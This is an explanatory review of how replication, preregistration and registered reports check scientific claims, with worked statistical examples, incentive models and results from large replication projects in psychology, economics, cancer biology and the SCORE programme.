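# Replication, Preregistration and Registered Reports as Delayed Checks on Scientific Claims

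## How replication, preregistration and registered reports check a claim

In ordinary peer review, reviewers judge a finished study from its authors' own account. Replication, preregistration and registered reports add checks that address this weakness. Replication tests a claim with data that the original study did not use, usually years after publication. Researchers who preregister a study file a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, and readers can compare the eventual paper with that record. Before a registered report has any results, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the article.

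### What a peer reviewer does not see

A peer reviewer is an expert whom a journal asks to judge a finished manuscript, which presents a question, a method, results and a conclusion. The reviewer does not see analyses that the authors tried but left out, or similar studies that found nothing and that nobody wrote up.

Suppose a psychologist suspects that a short walk improves memory. She sends 32 students on a ten-minute walk, has another 32 sit in a room, and then asks everyone to memorise a list of 40 words. The walkers recall 2.1 more words on average. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 words, so the effect size, a measure of how much the groups differ, is about half a standard deviation.

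People's memories differ, though, and two randomly chosen groups would show some gap even if walking did nothing. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if there were no real effect. It is often misread as the probability that the claim is false. Many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Hers is about 0.04, so she has a finding.

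Now suppose that walking does help, but only by one word. A study of 64 students would then give a significant result only about one time in six. That probability is the study's statistical power, and she would need roughly 340 students in each group to raise it to 90%. Low power also distorts the significant results. In her study, only a gap of about two words or more is significant, so any significant result in favour of walking makes the one-word benefit look at least twice as large as it is.

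Suppose instead that walking does nothing, and that her first comparison gives a p-value of 0.30. She also tested recall the next day and timed the answers. She could drop the students who slept badly, or look at women and men separately. Each choice is defensible on its own, and methodologists call this freedom analytic flexibility, or researcher degrees of freedom. If she runs five independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Trying several analyses and reporting only the ones that "worked" is p-hacking, and a researcher can do it in good faith. If the significant result is for next-day recall among women, she may then write an introduction that predicts it. This is hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing.

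Publication bias can occur without flexible analysis. Suppose twenty laboratories each run the walking study with one honest test. If walking has no effect, about one of them will get a significant result by chance. That laboratory publishes its result, while the other nineteen leave theirs unpublished because journals prefer positive findings. Reviewers couldn't find the fault by reading the paper more closely, because everything in it is true.

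Published results look much as they would if such filtering were common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large replication project, collected 3,066 statistical claims from 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were significant. Without filtering, a literature could reach that share only if nearly every hypothesis were true and the typical study had power of about 90% or more.

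### Replication, reproduction and reanalysis

Other people can check a published claim in several ways, and researchers have used the names for these checks loosely. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, tried to settle their usage in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025).

Reproduction means running the original analysis again on the original data. Someone takes the psychologist's spreadsheet and checks whether they get the same 2.1 words and p-value of 0.04. This catches coding and copying errors. Reanalysis, which the Center calls a test of robustness, uses a different justifiable analysis to test the same question on the same data, for instance one that keeps the students she excluded. It shows how much the finding depends on her choices. Replication tests the question with independent data, either from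 new students or from an existing dataset that the original study did not use. A finding that passes one check may fail another. A p-hacked result can reproduce perfectly, because the same numbers go through the same steps, and still fail to replicate when somebody tests new students.

No replication is exact. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which features of the study matter to the claim, and when the results differ, people can reasonably disagree about whether the new study tested the same thing. Researchers also have to agree on what counts as success. The usual criterion is a statistically significant result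 in the original direction, and about half of the claims in that project met it.

These checks are forms of delayed verification. A journal accepts a claim, other researchers cite it and build on it, and the test comes later or, in most cases, never. *The prevalence of replications in psychology* reports 169 direct replications (close repeats of an earlier study) among 84,834 empirical articles published in 88 leading psychology journals between 2010 and 2021, or 0.2%. Fifty-four of the journals had published none. A looser search, in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, found some form of the word "replicate" in the title or abstract of 3.4% of articles. Neither figure is the share of claims that are ever tested, because some replications appear outside these journals, but both make a large share unlikely.

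### Filing a preregistration

Suppose the psychologist plans a larger walking study and wants readers to trust it. She can file her plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), which the Center for Open Science runs, or on AsPredicted, a simpler service at the University of Pennsylvania. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard OSF form, which has 14 mandatory questions and many optional fields, with the AsPredicted form, which has 11 prompts.

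She might answer that she expects walkers to recall more words than sitters ten minutes after learning them. She would test 340 students in each group and then stop, excluding anyone who does not finish the walk. She would judge the prediction by a single comparison of the two groups' averages, at a threshold of 0.05.

A preregistration can commit a researcher to a prediction, an analysis plan, or both. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, pointed out that registering a prediction makes it possible for the theory to fail, and registering an analysis plan limits false positives.

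The Center for Open Science advises in *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template* (2025) that researchers file their plan as close to the start of data collection as they can. The registry then records the date and locks the text. OSF lets researchers post an update later, with a note of what changed and why, but keeps the earlier version. They can also keep the plan private for up to four years on OSF and, according to Binney and colleagues, indefinitely on AsPredicted. No expert reviews the plan. OSF moderators screen out only violations of basic standards, so they would accept a plan "to test whether walking affects memory", even though it would leave researchers nearly as free as if they had filed no plan.

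After publication, a reader can compare a paper with its plan. The OSF help page on *Preregistration* lists four rules for authors: link to the plan, report the result of every planned test, label unplanned analyses, and list all other changes. Suppose the published paper rests on next-day recall in 610 students, but the linked plan specified ten-minute recall in 680. The differences may have innocent causes, such as a flu outbreak or a broken timer, and advocates describe a preregistration as "a plan, not a prison". But the reader now knows that the headline test was not the planned one, and can ask what happened to the planned test.

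That only works if somebody checks the plan. Binney and colleagues write that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to do so, even when the journal gives the paper a preregistration badge. So although researchers commit to a plan early, the check usually comes as late as a replication would and is just as optional.

### The two stages of a registered report

In a registered report, the journal itself makes the comparison, because its reviewers have already approved the plan. Many journals' rules follow a common pattern. The *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* set out this pattern in full and can be freely adapted.

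At Stage 1 the psychologist submits an introduction, a methods section, an analysis plan and any pilot data. Reviewers ask whether the question is worth answering, whether the hypotheses make sense, whether the method could answer the question, and whether another researcher could repeat the study from the description alone. Under the template guidelines, every planned test must have power of at least 0.9, calculated from the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because publication bias inflates published effects. Her original 64 students would be too few. Reviewers would ask her for the smallest benefit worth knowing about, and if she answered that it was one word, they would want about 680 students.

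They would also want quality checks that don't depend on whether walking works. If nearly everyone recalls all 40 words, for example, the test has no room to show an improvement. Authors state these "outcome-neutral" conditions in advance so that nobody can later invent a flaw in the data to explain away an unwelcome result.

When the reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which means it will publish the article whatever the result, provided she follows the plan and interprets the findings sensibly. She registers the approved protocol in a public repository, openly or under a temporary embargo, and only then collects data, keeping a log of the dates. If something goes wrong, she has to consult the editor before data collection ends. The editor can approve a small change, which she then reports in the paper. If the change is large, she must withdraw the manuscript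 and start again at Stage 1.

In July 2024, for example, PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews registered reports independently of any journal, granted in-principle acceptance to Charlott Wendt and Guido Hesselmann's study of unconscious priming. The plan was to test 34 participants, and it had gone through three rounds of review with five expert reviewers. The editor would have preferred more specific, directional hypotheses but accepted the plan anyway.

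At Stage 2 the authors add the results and discussion. They cannot change the hypotheses, and they can edit the introduction only to make corrections and change the tense. They must report every registered analysis, except in rare cases where everyone agrees an analysis was mistaken, and put unplanned analyses under a separate heading. The manuscript then goes back to the reviewers, usually the same ones.

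A registered report can still be rejected at Stage 2. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* allows rejection if the data fail a crucial quality check or if the authors departed from the approved procedure. Reviewers also check that the rationale and hypotheses are unchanged and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Null or uninteresting results are not grounds for rejection, and neither are doubts about the method that first occur to a reviewer at Stage 2. Some journals allow an alternative to outright rejection. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* page warns that editors may revoke in-principle acceptance over serious deviations, but the paper may still appear as an ordinary article. Binney and colleagues report that rejection at Stage 2 is almost unheard of in practice.

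Authors may also withdraw after in-principle acceptance, but PCI Registered Reports then publishes the protocol along with the stated reason. In an ordinary registered report, they cannot drop one disappointing experiment and publish the rest.

Some studies use data that already exist, so PCI Registered Reports grades proposals by how much the authors could already know. The grades range from Level 6, where no data exist yet, to Level 1, where the authors have seen the key variables but certify that they have not run the planned analyses. Authors at Level 1 must also take strict precautions, such as using a much more demanding significance threshold. Authors who already know the outcome are not eligible.

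### Which problem each format addresses

If the psychologist quietly switches from ten-minute recall to next-day recall among women, anyone who compares her preregistration with her paper can see the change, but the preregistration doesn't prevent it. In a registered report, the switch must pass reviewers who approved the original measure, and she can at most report the new result as exploratory.

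The nineteen laboratories with null results are a harder case. If they had all preregistered, a persistent searcher could discover that the studies took place, but their results might still be unpublished because a journal could choose to publish only the twentieth. In-principle acceptance removes that choice. Binney and colleagues accordingly rate ordinary preregistration "low" for control of both researcher bias and publication bias, and standard registered reports "high" for both. These ratings are experienced researchers' judgements, not measurements.

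Neither format protects against chance. When there is no effect, a single planned test at the 0.05 threshold still gives a false positive one time in twenty, and only new data can show that the result was wrong.

### Origins

Registration began in medicine as a way to help patients find studies they could join. Before 2000, according to *Preregistration Essentials* by Haber, Mellor and colleagues, the US government funded thousands of medical studies, but no central registry listed them for patients. ClinicalTrials.gov and the ISRCTN registry both opened in 2000, and according to *Open Science 2.0* they now hold more than half a million registrations. People soon noticed that they could also use a public list of trials to see where researchers had never reported their results, or had reported something other than what they set out to measure. From 2005, the leading medical editors refused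 to publish unregistered trials.

A crisis led psychology to registered reports. In 2011 a prominent journal published experiments that used the field's normal methods and seemed to show people sensing future events. Doubts spread, and *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* traces the crisis to such implausible findings and to a major project in which fewer than 40% of studies replicated. The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013. The principle was older. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal had proposed judging studies by their procedures alone in 1966, and a parapsychology journal reviewed plans before results from 1976. After *Cortex* adopted the format it spread, and more than 300 journals now offer it. PCI Registered Reports followed in 2021, according to FORRT's *PCI Registered Reports* entry. It charges authors nothing and publishes its reviews, and a network of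 partner journals has agreed to accept the articles it recommends without further review.

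## Theory: what advance commitment can and cannot show

Advocates of preregistration want it to make significant results more trustworthy. A short calculation shows how much it could help and which sources of error it would not reduce.

### The share of significant findings that are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the calculation famous. It treats every hypothesis as either true or false and combines the power of the tests with two other numbers. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a test of a false one comes out significant anyway. The share of significant findings that are true is then:

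prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They would get significant results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones. Only 80 of these 125 findings, or 64%, would be true, even though nobody had done anything wrong. If flexible analysis raised the false-positive rate to 30% while power stayed the same, 270 of the false hypotheses would produce significant results, and the true share would drop to 80 of 350, or 23%.

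Holding power fixed is a simplification, because bias also leads researchers to report some true effects they would otherwise have missed. Ioannidis writes bias as *u*, the proportion of otherwise non-significant analyses that researchers present as findings. A *u* of 0.26 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 30% and power from 80% to 85%, so the share of findings that are true is 24%, instead of the 23% calculated with power fixed.

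The same numbers can be used to calculate how often replications should succeed. Suppose each replication has 90% power and succeeds only if it is significant in the original direction. Replications of true findings then succeed 90% of the time, and replications of false ones succeed 2.5% of the time, because half of the 5% that are significant by chance point the other way. With a 5% false-positive rate in the original studies, 64% of the original findings are true, so the expected replication rate is 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 2.5%, or 58.5%. With a 30% false-positive rate, it is 22.5%. So even if all researchers in a field followed every rule, about four in ten replications would fail on average.

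A successful replication is strong evidence in both fields. About 98% of the findings that pass are true in the well-behaved field, and 91% in the flexible one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in response to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

Such figures are only as reliable as their inputs, which nobody has measured directly. Ioannidis's estimates range from 85% true, for a well-run and adequately powered randomised trial that starts from even odds, to about 0.1% for searches through thousands of genes. In their response, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model limits how much any study can show. In the example, if *u* stays at 0.26, only 30% of significant findings are true even when a study is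 large enough to eliminate chance errors. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with or without bias, and that even without it the true share probably stays below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large. This dispute is about the values that go into the formula and leaves the formula itself intact. Preregistration is an attempt to lower *u*, and only data can show whether it succeeds.

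### Why published effects are too large

Selecting significant results also inflates estimates of true effects, as in the walking example. According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, the selected estimates are too large on average unless power is close to one, because studies that overestimate the effect by chance are more likely to reach significance.

With 32 students per group and a real benefit of one word, the average significant result in favour of walking would be about 2.5 words. Methodologists measure this overestimate with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives a ratio of about 3.5 for a small effect tested with 10% power. Selection doesn't account for all of that, because the ratio ignores the sign of each estimate and would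 be 1.4 even if it included the nonsignificant results. At 80% power, the exaggeration is only about 12%.

Inflated effects lead replicators to choose samples that are too small. Someone who assumes that the benefit is 2.5 words will calculate that 54 students per group give 90% power. Because the real benefit is one word, the power is only about 25%, and the replication will probably fail even though walking helps.

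Preregistration alone does not cure this, because journals can still choose the lucky studies. In-principle acceptance does address it.

### How flexible analysis produces false positives

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used ordinary methods to "show" that listening to a song can make people younger, which is impossible. They had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The data were real, but they had left out the other things they measured and tried.

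They then simulated how much such freedom matters by generating 15,000 samples of random data with no effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counting how often at least one of a set of defensible analyses was significant. For each false-positive rate, the table below also shows what the formula implies for the 1,000 hypotheses above, assuming power of 80% in the original studies and 90% in the replications.

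| Choices left open | False-positive rate | Findings that are true | Expected replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 58.5% |
| Outcome measure | 9.5% | 48% | 44.8% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% | 38% | 35.9% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and adjustment for gender | 30.9% | 22% | 22.0% |
| All of these, and which of three conditions to report | 60.7% | 13% | 13.7% |

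"Sample size" here means testing once, adding ten people per group if the result is not significant, and testing again. The 30% in the worked example therefore requires only three familiar kinds of flexibility. The simulated researcher uses all three and reports a significant result whenever there is one, so the figures show what flexibility permits but do not measure how often real researchers go that far.

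Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is a problem even for the many researchers who truthfully say they ran only one. If the data had looked different, those researchers would have chosen another analysis, just as reasonably.

Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analysis choices, such as exclusions, measures and subgroups. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing the data. If she instead decides along the way, her choices depend on the data and the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). A p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets that chance might have produced, so it is only correct if it accounts for what she would have done with each of them.

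Suppose walking has no effect, and the psychologist looks at the averages for women and men before testing anything. The gap looks clearer among women, so she tests the women. She would have tested the men if the gap had looked clearer among them. She runs one test and sees one p-value, but the result is significant whenever either test would have been, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

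Gelman and Loken's examples include Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on sensing future events. In the first experiment, Bem reported that students could predict the position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. He defended the result by saying he had predicted an effect for erotic pictures in advance, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt him. But the same theory would also have fit a result in which students did *worse* than chance with erotic pictures, since arousal might interfere with their powers, or one that differed between men and women. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, so a plan that commits a researcher only to the scientific hypothesis leaves most choices about the analysis open.

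Some forks in an analysis seem too routine to mention. Psychologist Mark Rubin's page *the garden of forking paths* gives the example of dropping a question from a scale because it fits badly with the other questions in that sample. A researcher can include a rule for this in her plan if she thinks of it beforehand.

### Commitment as a problem of incentives

Gelman and Loken's researcher needs no bad motive. Economists have asked what a plan is worth when there is one.

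*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) begins with a researcher who analyses data only for her own benefit. If her preferences are consistent over time, she gains nothing from committing to a plan in advance, because she has no reason to cheat herself. A plan becomes useful when someone with different aims has to act on her report. In the paper's model, an analyst, such as a drug company, reports to a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The analyst always wants a "yes". She knows which results exist, and may also know which hypotheses are promising. She can hide results but cannot falsify them, and the decision-maker can't tell a hidden result from an experiment that never took place.

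One of their examples has ten possible results, each available to the analyst with a probability between 50% and 90%. If there is no real effect, a decision-maker who takes the reported results at face value and applies a 5% test to them will wrongly find an effect about half the time. If he instead insists on seeing all ten results, he will reject nearly every true claim too, because some results are usually missing for innocent reasons. With a plan, the analyst first states which results she will have. The decision-maker applies the 5% test to exactly those results and assumes the worst about any that go missing. His false-positive rate returns to 5%, and he detects real effects considerably more often than under the best rule without a plan.

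The analyst's plan is informative only if she states it before she knows the results, because afterwards she would name whichever results looked best. Kasy and Spiess prove that without an advance message, no workable decision rule can use the analyst's private expertise. This case for preregistration is more generous to analysts than the usual one about preventing cheating, since the plan lets the reader rely on the judgement of an expert who has a stake in the result about which test to run.

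Their result also implies that when a paper omits a planned result, readers should assume it was as unfavourable to the claim as possible. Few readers do this, and those who never open the plan can't. The model leaves out fabricated data, the labour of writing plans, reviewers who ask for more results, and the researcher's reputation.

Selective reporting can mislead without any significance test. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, gives an example in which 20% of treated people do well, against 10% of untreated people. The treatment looks better because the treated people mostly came from a group with better prospects. Once the analyst compares like with like, the expected success rate is 12.5% with treatment and 25% without. A researcher who leaves out the group variable reports nothing false, but a policymaker who guards against the worst case will then choose the wrong option.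 Rosenthal proves that in models of treatment effects like this one, a researcher can steer such a policymaker to any choice by withholding very little. If a plan names the variables in advance, readers can see when one has been left out.

### When a plan is not worth its cost

Advance commitment has drawbacks even for honest researchers. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a decision rule chosen for its good worst-case performance can recommend something that a reasonable researcher would reject once she has seen the data. For instance, she may commit to a flexible estimator and then find its estimate too noisy to use. She also cannot foresee everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions researchers who filed ten additional plans, 368 pages in total, to cover new outcomes in follow-up papers. In that paper's model, the researcher registers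 the analysis that looks best beforehand, learns from the data that another would be better, and reports both.

Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, also model the journal's choice of which results to publish. In their model, the journal aims to direct readers' limited attention to results that will change their decisions. Researchers will run a study only if the chance of publication is high enough to justify its cost. To attract expensive studies, the journal therefore has to publish some results that don't change any reader's decisions.

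They compare a preregistered experiment, which the researcher has to pay for but cannot manipulate, with an equally precise observational study that costs her nothing extra. She can shift the observational result, at a cost of *c* per unit of bias. If the experiment is cheap enough to attract researchers without lower standards for publication, the journal should prefer it. If it is so expensive that the extra loss to the journal exceeds 1/*c*², the journal should prefer the observational study. This threshold is the square of the largest shift she would make. Publication is worth 1 to her, so she will never shift a result by more than 1/*c*, and in the model the harm to readers grows with the square of the error. If each unit of bias costs her 2, for example, she shifts the result by at most half a unit, and the threshold is 0.25. For losses between zero and the threshold, the proposition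 does not settle which study is better.

The cost in this model covers the whole experiment, including staff and grant applications. The model therefore gives no reason to skip a plan that takes a few days to write when the study will happen anyway.

The model provides less support for registered reports. Jagadeesan and Viviano argue that publishing studies based on their design alone is not optimal, because it uses up readers' attention on unsurprising results. They suggest a separate repository that would give researchers some credit for those results. But in the model, a result is unsurprising only if readers would act the same way without it. When readers already believe a false claim, a null result is surprising, so the argument supports publishing it.

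### How large a penalty would deter false claims

If few claims come with a binding plan, the fear of a later check might keep researchers honest. A simple condition, constructed here as an illustration and not drawn from the literature, shows how much that fear would have to accomplish. A researcher gains nothing on average from knowingly making a false claim if:

chance of a check × chance of detection × discount for delay × penalty > gain

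Suppose other researchers check 1% of claims, and a check exposes a false claim 97.5% of the time, as in the replications above. To deter a false claim, the penalty must be about 103 times the gain if the check is immediate, and about 165 times if it comes after five years and the researcher discounts the future at 10% a year. If the gain is one publication, very few academic careers include a penalty that large.

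The chance of a check matters far more than the delay. Checking 10% of claims immediately would bring the multiple down to about 10. Raising the penalty instead would also punish honest researchers, because a failed replication does not show whether the original researcher cheated. In the well-behaved field above, 45 honest findings were false by bad luck, and their authors would receive the same penalty as frauds. A higher penalty also wouldn't deter the psychologist who tested only the women, since she doesn't know she has done anything wrong.

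With registered reports, the journal checks every article, so the threat of losing publication is a roughly sufficient penalty, but only for departures from the plan.

### Whether timing matters to evidence

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a plan adds anything to the evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. By this standard, two studies with identical data and a p-value of 0.04 can differ in severity. A false claim would have passed 5% of the time if the researcher had fixed her test in advance, which makes the test severe, but 61% of the time if she had all four of Simmons and colleagues' freedoms, which does not. Mayo presents the forking-paths argument as reasoning of this kind in *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014).

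*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) reviews this debate. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on Mayo's grounds. He accepts that researchers can prevent bias in other ways, but values a preregistered plan because it lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving the prediction wrong. Rubin replies that readers need not know which decisions came before the data, provided the researchers show their integrity by other means.

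The difference between these positions is smaller than it seems, because severity depends on the procedure the researchers followed, and a dated plan is one piece of evidence about that procedure. The plan adds little if the dataset allows only a few analyses and the researchers report them all, but it is almost the only evidence readers have if the researchers could have run thousands in private.

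Rubin's sharper objection, from 2025, is that a plan helps readers judge severity only if it allows no deviations. Once researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it, the planned test's error rate no longer applies to the procedure they followed. Lakens counters that some deviations make a conclusion more valid, for example when the data violate the planned test's assumptions. Reporting both analyses solves much of the problem, because the planned test keeps its known error rate and readers can treat the revised one with more suspicion.

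Rubin and Chris Donkin have also argued that exploratory tests can be more convincing than confirmatory ones, because a researcher who is openly exploring has less reason to manipulate the result. That may be true, but in Gelman and Loken's argument the false-positive rate rises even when the researcher has no bad motive.

Another criticism is that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, and that correct significance testing is no substitute. The formula partly supports them, because preregistration can lower the false-positive rate but doesn't change the prior probability that a hypothesis is true. If only 1 in 100 of a weak theory's hypotheses is true, just 14% of significant findings will be true, even with flawless plans, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If half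 of a strong theory's hypotheses are true, 73% of significant findings will be true at the same power, even with a false-positive rate of 30%.

The reply is that failed predictions give researchers a reason to strengthen their theories. If a theory's supporters can find a significant result in almost any dataset, they never have to face a failed prediction and have little reason to improve the theory. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky therefore hold that preregistration is necessary for credibility in research that tests theories, but not in exploratory research. On this view, better theory and advance commitment serve different purposes, and researchers in a field with weak theories should expect their preregistered predictions to fail often.

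### Hacking that happens before registration

A dishonest researcher can defeat a registry by running the study first and filing the plan afterwards, because the plan's date stamp doesn't show when the data were collected. An AI agent that can repeat an analysis many times in private would make this easier.

Maziarz describes a subtler practice that breaks no rule, which he calls pre-hacking. Researchers choose a design because they expect it to give a novel, publishable result, preregister it in full, and follow the plan exactly. For example, a drug company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. It can also compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects, so that the control group responds less. The p-values are all accurate, but the design favours the result the company wanted.

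His argument assumes that journals reward novelty and that results are fragile. After a positive finding appears, editors become more eager to publish papers that contradict it, and early replications in some fields conflict with the original more often than chance would predict. Results are fragile because defensible differences in design and analysis can change them. Teams that compete for attention will therefore register different designs, and the field will accumulate careful, preregistered studies with conflicting results.

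Suppose ten teams each test all 1,000 hypotheses from the worked example, with perfect plans and a 5% false-positive rate. At least one team will get a significant result for about 361 of the 900 false hypotheses and for practically all of the 100 true ones. If a reader sees only the positive reports, 22% of the effects they claim are real, about the same as when a single team had a false-positive rate of 30%.

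A complete registry would let that reader find the other nine tests of each hypothesis. Maziarz answers that counting them is not enough, because the designs differ and their results vary by more than chance. He is right that a plan cannot reconcile studies that measured different things. But he doesn't estimate how often researchers pre-hack, and pre-hacking only works if they can guess which design will produce the result they want. Conflicting results from honest studies also show that an effect depends on conditions the original claim left out. Maziarz suggests testing interventions whose effects are large enough to survive changes of design, running many defensible analyses of the same data, and allowing for real differences between studies when judging whether a replication has succeeded.

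## Replications of published claims with new data

Since 2015, several large projects have repeated published studies and counted how many results replicated. In the social sciences about half did, and the effects were usually much smaller in the replications. Rates were lower in laboratory biology, and the best-known cancer project did not finish most of its planned experiments.

### Psychology and economics, 2015 to 2018

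In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. Teams picked studies they were able to run, asked the original authors for materials and comments, and used samples that gave them 92% power on average to detect the original effect. Of the 97 results that had originally been significant, 35 were significant again in the same direction, or 36%. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to one of 0.20. (A correlation of 0 means that two measurements have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.)

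In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated all 18 experiments of a common type that two top economics journals had published between 2011 and 2014, which left them less choice about what to replicate. Eleven replicated (61%), and the effects in the replications averaged about two-thirds of the original size. With so few studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

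Camerer and another team then repeated 21 social science experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015. They first collected enough data for 90% power to detect an effect three-quarters as large as the original. If the result was not significant, they added participants until they had 90% power to detect an effect half as large. Adding participants made them more likely to detect small real effects, but testing twice also raised the chance of a false positive. Thirteen of the 21 experiments replicated (62%), and the average effect was about half the original.

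### The objection that a replication tested something else

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) objected that many of the psychology replications had changed something important. In one original study, Stanford students watched a video of other Stanford students discussing admissions policy. The replicators showed it to students in Amsterdam. Gilbert and colleagues also found that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan in advance, compared with 15% of the others. This difference is hard to interpret because authors who doubted their own finding had a reason to withhold approval.

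In *Many Labs 5*, Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested whether flawed protocols explained why some replications had failed. They took ten replications whose designs the original authors had questioned, revised the protocols through expert peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories. The revisions barely changed the median correlation, which was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

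*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) looked for differences between populations. Its organisers chose 28 findings whose studies were short enough to run together, and used the same protocols on 125 samples in 36 countries and territories, about 15,000 people. Fifteen of the findings replicated (54%). If the other 13 were real effects that appear only in certain populations, their results should have varied between samples. But only one of the effects that were near zero overall varied significantly.

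Hidden differences can still explain a particular failure to replicate, but these two projects make them a poor general explanation, at least for short psychology experiments. Anyone who offers that explanation should name the difference and test it.

### Cancer biology and the Brazilian laboratories

Concern about whether findings in biology replicate began in industry. Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*, recall that researchers at the drug companies Bayer and Amgen had reported that they could not replicate many published findings, in cancer biology and elsewhere. In response, Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014), in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, announced that they would repeat selected experiments from 50 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and would publish each plan as a registered report before starting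 work.

The plan grew to 193 experiments from 53 papers, according to a companion paper on the project's difficulties. The team completed 50 of them (26%), from 23 papers. None of the 193 original descriptions was detailed enough for the team to write a protocol without asking the authors, and about a third of the authors did not reply or gave no useful help.

*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 29 papers for which the project team had published a replication plan. The team finished the replications for 18 papers, completed some of the experiments for five, got only incomplete outcomes for two, and stopped before getting any outcomes for four. The reasons for not finishing included ordinary technical trouble and methods that behaved unexpectedly. Nobody knows how the missing experiments would have turned out. If papers with vague methods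 also have weaker findings, the completed replications make the field look better than it is.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021, *eLife*), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, report on 158 effects from the completed experiments, of which 136 were originally positive and 22 null. They could compare statistical tests for 112 effects, and they judged each of these by five criteria for success. At least three criteria were met by 39 of the 97 positive effects (40%) and 12 of the 15 null effects (80%). The 80% is weaker evidence of successful replication than it appears, because two small experiments can easily both find no effect. Effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a mean of 1.19 standard deviations compared with 5.41 in the original experiments. A few very large original effects distort those means, but the median positive effect also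 fell by 85%.

Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare the field to a diagnostic machine for choosing which ideas should go on to clinical trials. Judging by these results, many of the findings it selects do not replicate. Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody has measured how often it misses real effects. A screen that passes many false leads may be worth having if it rarely discards real ones, but a project that repeats mostly positive findings cannot measure how often that happens.

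*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025) reports replications of experiments drawn at random from papers by Brazilian research groups. The experiments were limited to three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze used to study anxiety in rodents. More than 50 laboratories took part, and the organisers wanted three of them to repeat each experiment. An independent committee accepted 97 replications of 47 experiments as valid. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the organisers applied, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications. Restricting the methods made the work manageable, but the rates provide little evidence about biology that uses other techniques.

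### SCORE: from 3,900 papers to 164

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to test whether people and machines can predict which claims are credible. Its organisers needed replications to score the predictions against, and the Center for Open Science coordinated these replications. The Center also published separate studies that reran the original analyses or reanalysed the original data.

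*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* describes how SCORE chose its claims. The organisers began with 27,407 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018 and drew a random sample of 3,900, stratified by journal and year. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication. Teams started replications for 198 papers and finished them for 164, from 54 journals. Those 164 papers are about 4% of the random sample, and the last steps in selecting them were not random.

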